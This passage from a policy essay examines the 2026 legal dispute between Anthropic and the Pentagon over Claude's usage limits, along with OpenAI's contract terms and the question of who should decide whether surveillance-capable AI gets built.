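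A better model would therefore weaken the published case against autonomous weapons while making the surveillance more dangerous. Privately, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so its private objections to the two uses differed less.

The Pentagon argued that decisions about lawful military operations belong to an elected president and the officials he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over those decisions and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, added that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic had told the Pentagon it did not object to the operation. Michael also said Anthropic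 had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its limits.

The department's supporters make a narrower argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. The concern is serious because an army can't easily replace its software during an operation.

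On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The formal letter was narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

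### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. A month later, a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation he had made under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describe the appeal ruling.

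| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a system so as to deny its function |
| Whether Anthropic qualifies | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Did no harm that would change the result |
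| Outcome | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the designation in force |

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. The government had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while the two limits were in force. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government had also stopped arguing that Anthropic had secret access to models the company had already delivered. Lin said the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked but could not punish a company for its opinions.

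The Washington majority replied that the danger didn't depend on secret access. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old version for ever. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

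Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her argument is stronger on this point. The majority's rule would let the government treat almost any limit built into an AI product as a security threat, which gives companies a strong reason not to build in limits.

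On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

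Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon expected to finish replacing Claude in classified work by October. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that the department had moved about 90% of that work off Claude by September. In June, a presidential memo had barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves.

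### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the department was breaking with Anthropic. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the company's three "red lines", which forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Two of these closely resemble the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but OpenAI's contract handles them differently.

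| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The customer must follow a usage policy | The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | The policy forbids it | OpenAI first relied on existing law and its own safeguards, then added stricter wording |
| Autonomous weapons | The policy forbids lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI relies on law, department policy, and keeping its models in the cloud and off weapons |
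| Checks during use | None that Anthropic can see | OpenAI runs its own safety software, with its staff involved |
| If the law changes | The limits stay the same | OpenAI says that today's laws and policies still apply |

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it is confident the department cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because existing laws "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance. Amodei thought those laws were the problem, since they let the government buy personal records without a warrant. If he is right, a promise to follow the law would not prevent such purchases. After critics complained that the terms were vague, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced additions meant to stop domestic spying. He also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use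 OpenAI's services (The Intercept, 2026).

OpenAI also claims that the contract fixes the current standards even if the law changes, but the blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, is unsure that it does.

In one respect, OpenAI's arrangement gives it more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it will run and update programs that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines, while Anthropic had to trust its customer to keep its word. The Pentagon had called Anthropic's ability to alter a model's guardrails a danger, yet it accepted a supplier that updates its guardrails while the system is in use. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about the words "all lawful purposes". OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

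### Governments and courts

Elected governments have the best claim to make rules for everyone. Unlike with companies, voters can remove them, and their laws also bind the rival that would take a contract another company refused. But the Anthropic dispute was with the executive branch. Congress had never voted to allow AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans; it had only failed to forbid some of the methods. A supplier that refuses to help with such surveillance isn't overruling voters, because they haven't been asked about it.

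The best argument against leaving the decision to governments is that they are the customers for the most dangerous tools. In the invented demonstration, the government chooses the targets, buys the software and writes the law. If it alone could also decide whether System B should exist, it would readily approve the system.

Judges can protect people a majority would sacrifice, as the European Court of Human Rights did for the protester in the Moscow metro. They must also give reasons, which a minister or an executive can often avoid. But judges usually see a system only after someone has built it, they answer only the questions the parties raise, and they hesitate to overrule governments on security. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. No one the government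 might watch was a party to either case. The American courts have therefore ruled on contracts, notice and free speech without deciding whether mass domestic surveillance with AI is acceptable.

Courts are also only as independent as the government allows. A government that appoints obedient judges can get System B approved and then cite the approval as proof that it respects the law.

### Companies and engineers

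Stone and Mittelstadt say that anyone whose decisions about a system's design or use substantially affect other people needs to justify that power. This applies much more to a company that sells System B than to one that refuses, because selling helps a government gain power over the critics, while refusing gives the company no power over them. Companies turn down customers every day, and we rarely demand that they have a democratic mandate to do so.

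A company's refusal starts to resemble government when the customer has no other supplier. If one company made the only usable model, its unelected board would in practice set the army's rules. Anthropic was not in that position, so the Pentagon could complain of expense and delay, but hardly of a veto. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon replaced most of Anthropic's classified work within about seven months.

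Companies also can't be relied on to limit what they build. They need revenue, and new managers can drop old promises, as Google did with its promises about weapons and surveillance. Companies choose whom to protect, too. Anthropic refused mass surveillance of Americans but supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and a dissident in another country had no say in that decision. A company that did business only with its own repressive government would probably set no limits on surveillance.

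Engineers often know before anyone else what a system can do, and they may notice a dangerous use that their managers have missed or would prefer to ignore. They have the right to decide what they will build, just as a doctor may decline to take part in an execution. But their expertise doesn't give them the right to decide for the rest of us, any more than skill at investing gives someone the right to take over a friend's bank account. Engineers are also a small, well-paid group who are seldom subject to the systems they build, and most of them can be replaced if they refuse.

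Employees of AI companies can still help others make informed decisions. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco, warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google did the same in Washington, although their employers were competing for the same customer. This modest role suits people who have relevant knowledge but no mandate to decide, though in a dictatorship they may lose their freedom for taking it on.

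### The people a system would be used on

People whom a system would watch or score have the most to lose, and they often know things its designers don't. Sometimes they manage to refuse it. In 2018 the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-regulated housing complex in Brooklyn, asked New York State for permission to install face recognition at its entrances. More than 130 tenants formally objected, many of them Black women who said the building already had plenty of cameras. The owner dropped the plan in November 2019.

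It helped the tenants that they knew about the plan in advance, a regulator had to approve it, they could easily find each other, and ordinary keys already worked. Amsterdam's Participation Council also knew about Smart Check in advance and asked the city to stop, but the city had asked only for the council's advice. The two cases differed less in the quality of the objections than in the objectors' power to cause trouble.

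Giving affected people a formal veto is hard because someone must decide who counts as affected. In the search for 200 violent suspects, the cameras scan 10,000 people, including the suspects. If each person scanned has a veto, any one of the suspects can block the search. If a majority decides, the search can go ahead, but the same rule lets 9,800 people in the other country vote to search for the 200 critics.

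A better rule might give a veto to the people who bear the serious harm, unless an independent court finds that they have done something to deserve it. This would take the veto away from the violent suspects but not from the critics. It works only if a court will rule that criticising the government is not a crime, so the problem of obedient judges remains. The rule is more practical for schools, housing and welfare offices, where the affected people are easy to identify and the institution can't jail them for objecting.

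### Rules for deciding in advance

Some proposals try to settle in advance when to stop a technology. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 16, each country that joins "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

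The provision usefully requires officials to consider a ban, and opposition politicians and journalists can ask to see the assessment. But the convention only requires a country to assess the need for a ban, whereas the EU has already banned particular practices outright. The country itself also judges which uses are incompatible. The convention leaves out national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. A government that wants System B can call the critics a security threat, or carry out the assessment and conclude that no ban is needed.

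In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

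Unlike the convention, this rule applies before anyone builds the system and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it. Because the rule requires both conditions, scientists couldn't impose the technology on an unwilling public, and public enthusiasm couldn't override scientists' doubts about safety. The statement is very short and leaves out who would measure the consensus or the support. Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction is a problem for the second condition, because a poll can show that people accept a technology without showing that anyone is entitled to control it. A referendum after a free debate would come closer to establishing that entitlement.

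The larger difficulty is that "controllably" does not specify who is in control. System B is not superintelligence, but it illustrates the problem. Scientists could agree that it works exactly as intended, and the government's pollsters could report strong support, since few people will tell a stranger that they oppose a system for finding critics. A superintelligence that obeyed such a government could meet the two conditions in the same way. The conditions guard well against a technology that escapes everyone's control, but they would do little to stop one that a repressive government controls completely.

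Requiring several bodies to agree before anyone builds a dangerous capability would give better protection. Suppose a legislature, a court, the company and its engineers each have a 50% chance of failing to stop a bad project. If they judge independently, all four fail only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But the requirement could also block good projects, such as the search for missing children. If each body wrongly stops one good project in ten, only about 66% get all four approvals (0.9⁴).

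The calculation assumes that the four checks operate independently. A government that controls its parliament, judges and companies makes all four decisions itself. The people who can still refuse are then mostly a foreign supplier, its engineers and the officials who license its exports. None of them is accountable to the 200 critics, and some may want the government's business.
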